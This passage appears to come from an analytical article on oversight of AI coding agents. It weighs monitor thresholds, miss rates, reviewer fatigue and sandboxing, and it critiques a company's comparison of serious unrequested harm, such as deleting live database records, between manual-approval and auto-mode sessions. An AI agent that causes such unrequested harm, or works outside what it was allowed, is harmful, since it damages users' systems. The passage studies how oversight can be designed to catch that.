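The overall miss rate reaches 17%, the same as the more lenient version's, when x, the share of actions that go unmonitored, is 11%. Above that share, the stricter version would catch fewer dangerous actions overall and still block far more harmless ones. If a quarter of actions went unmonitored, the overall miss rate would be 30%. Nobody has measured how many users would leave a strict monitor, and the users behind the 25% of sessions without checks had other reasons, including the constant requests for manual approval. Users who leave a monitor differ from the uninformed customers who leave a dealer because their dangerous actions continue unchecked.

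Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's AI reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to code. They want it to raise a problem only when the expected saving from a correct comment exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They let the reviewer miss more problems so that its comments would be more reliable, because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

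The same researchers use a stricter standard when they train models. An automated check that grades a model's work during training can raise many false alarms because no person has to read them. By this reasoning, the right threshold depends partly on who has to deal with a false rejection. It is less of a problem for an agent that can try again than for a busy programmer.

Asking people to review every doubtful action isn't a safe default either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that when reviewers tire, safety is highest if the system sends them only some of the actions it could.

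Companies can reduce approval requests without accepting more risk by limiting what the agent can damage. Anthropic says running Claude Code in a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. OpenAI advises users with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundaries first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. A sandbox lowers L for every action inside it, which lowers the break-even probability for those actions and lets the overseer be strict about the rest.

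Some users already adjust their own thresholds to the stakes. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who uses auto mode for most work but checks each command by hand when a session can change live systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving car company, does the same when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

Such choices are one reason Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions doesn't show that auto mode prevented serious unrequested harm. That harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

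How Anthropic selected the sessions causes a further problem. It took them from May and June 2026, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. The comparison counts harm rated at least 7 for severity, such as deleting records from a live database, though Anthropic found a gap at every level it tested.

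The two percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged sessions of each kind. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions, for example, serious harm in flagged sessions would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions. The auto mode figure would be higher, reversing the comparison, if they flagged more than about 2.6% of auto mode sessions.

Other differences favour manual approval. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, so an auto mode session may contain many more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. Auto mode could therefore look better when harm is counted per action than when it is counted per session.

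Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. That would be a large gain in useful work, but the evidence has the same weakness, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt auto mode.

Anthropic could answer both questions by assigning the starting mode at random and counting harm and completed work across all sessions. The change of default on 14 August is a partial substitute for that experiment, because people who started using Claude Code around then did not choose their starting mode. Those who started just before that date began with manual approval, and those who started just after began in auto mode.
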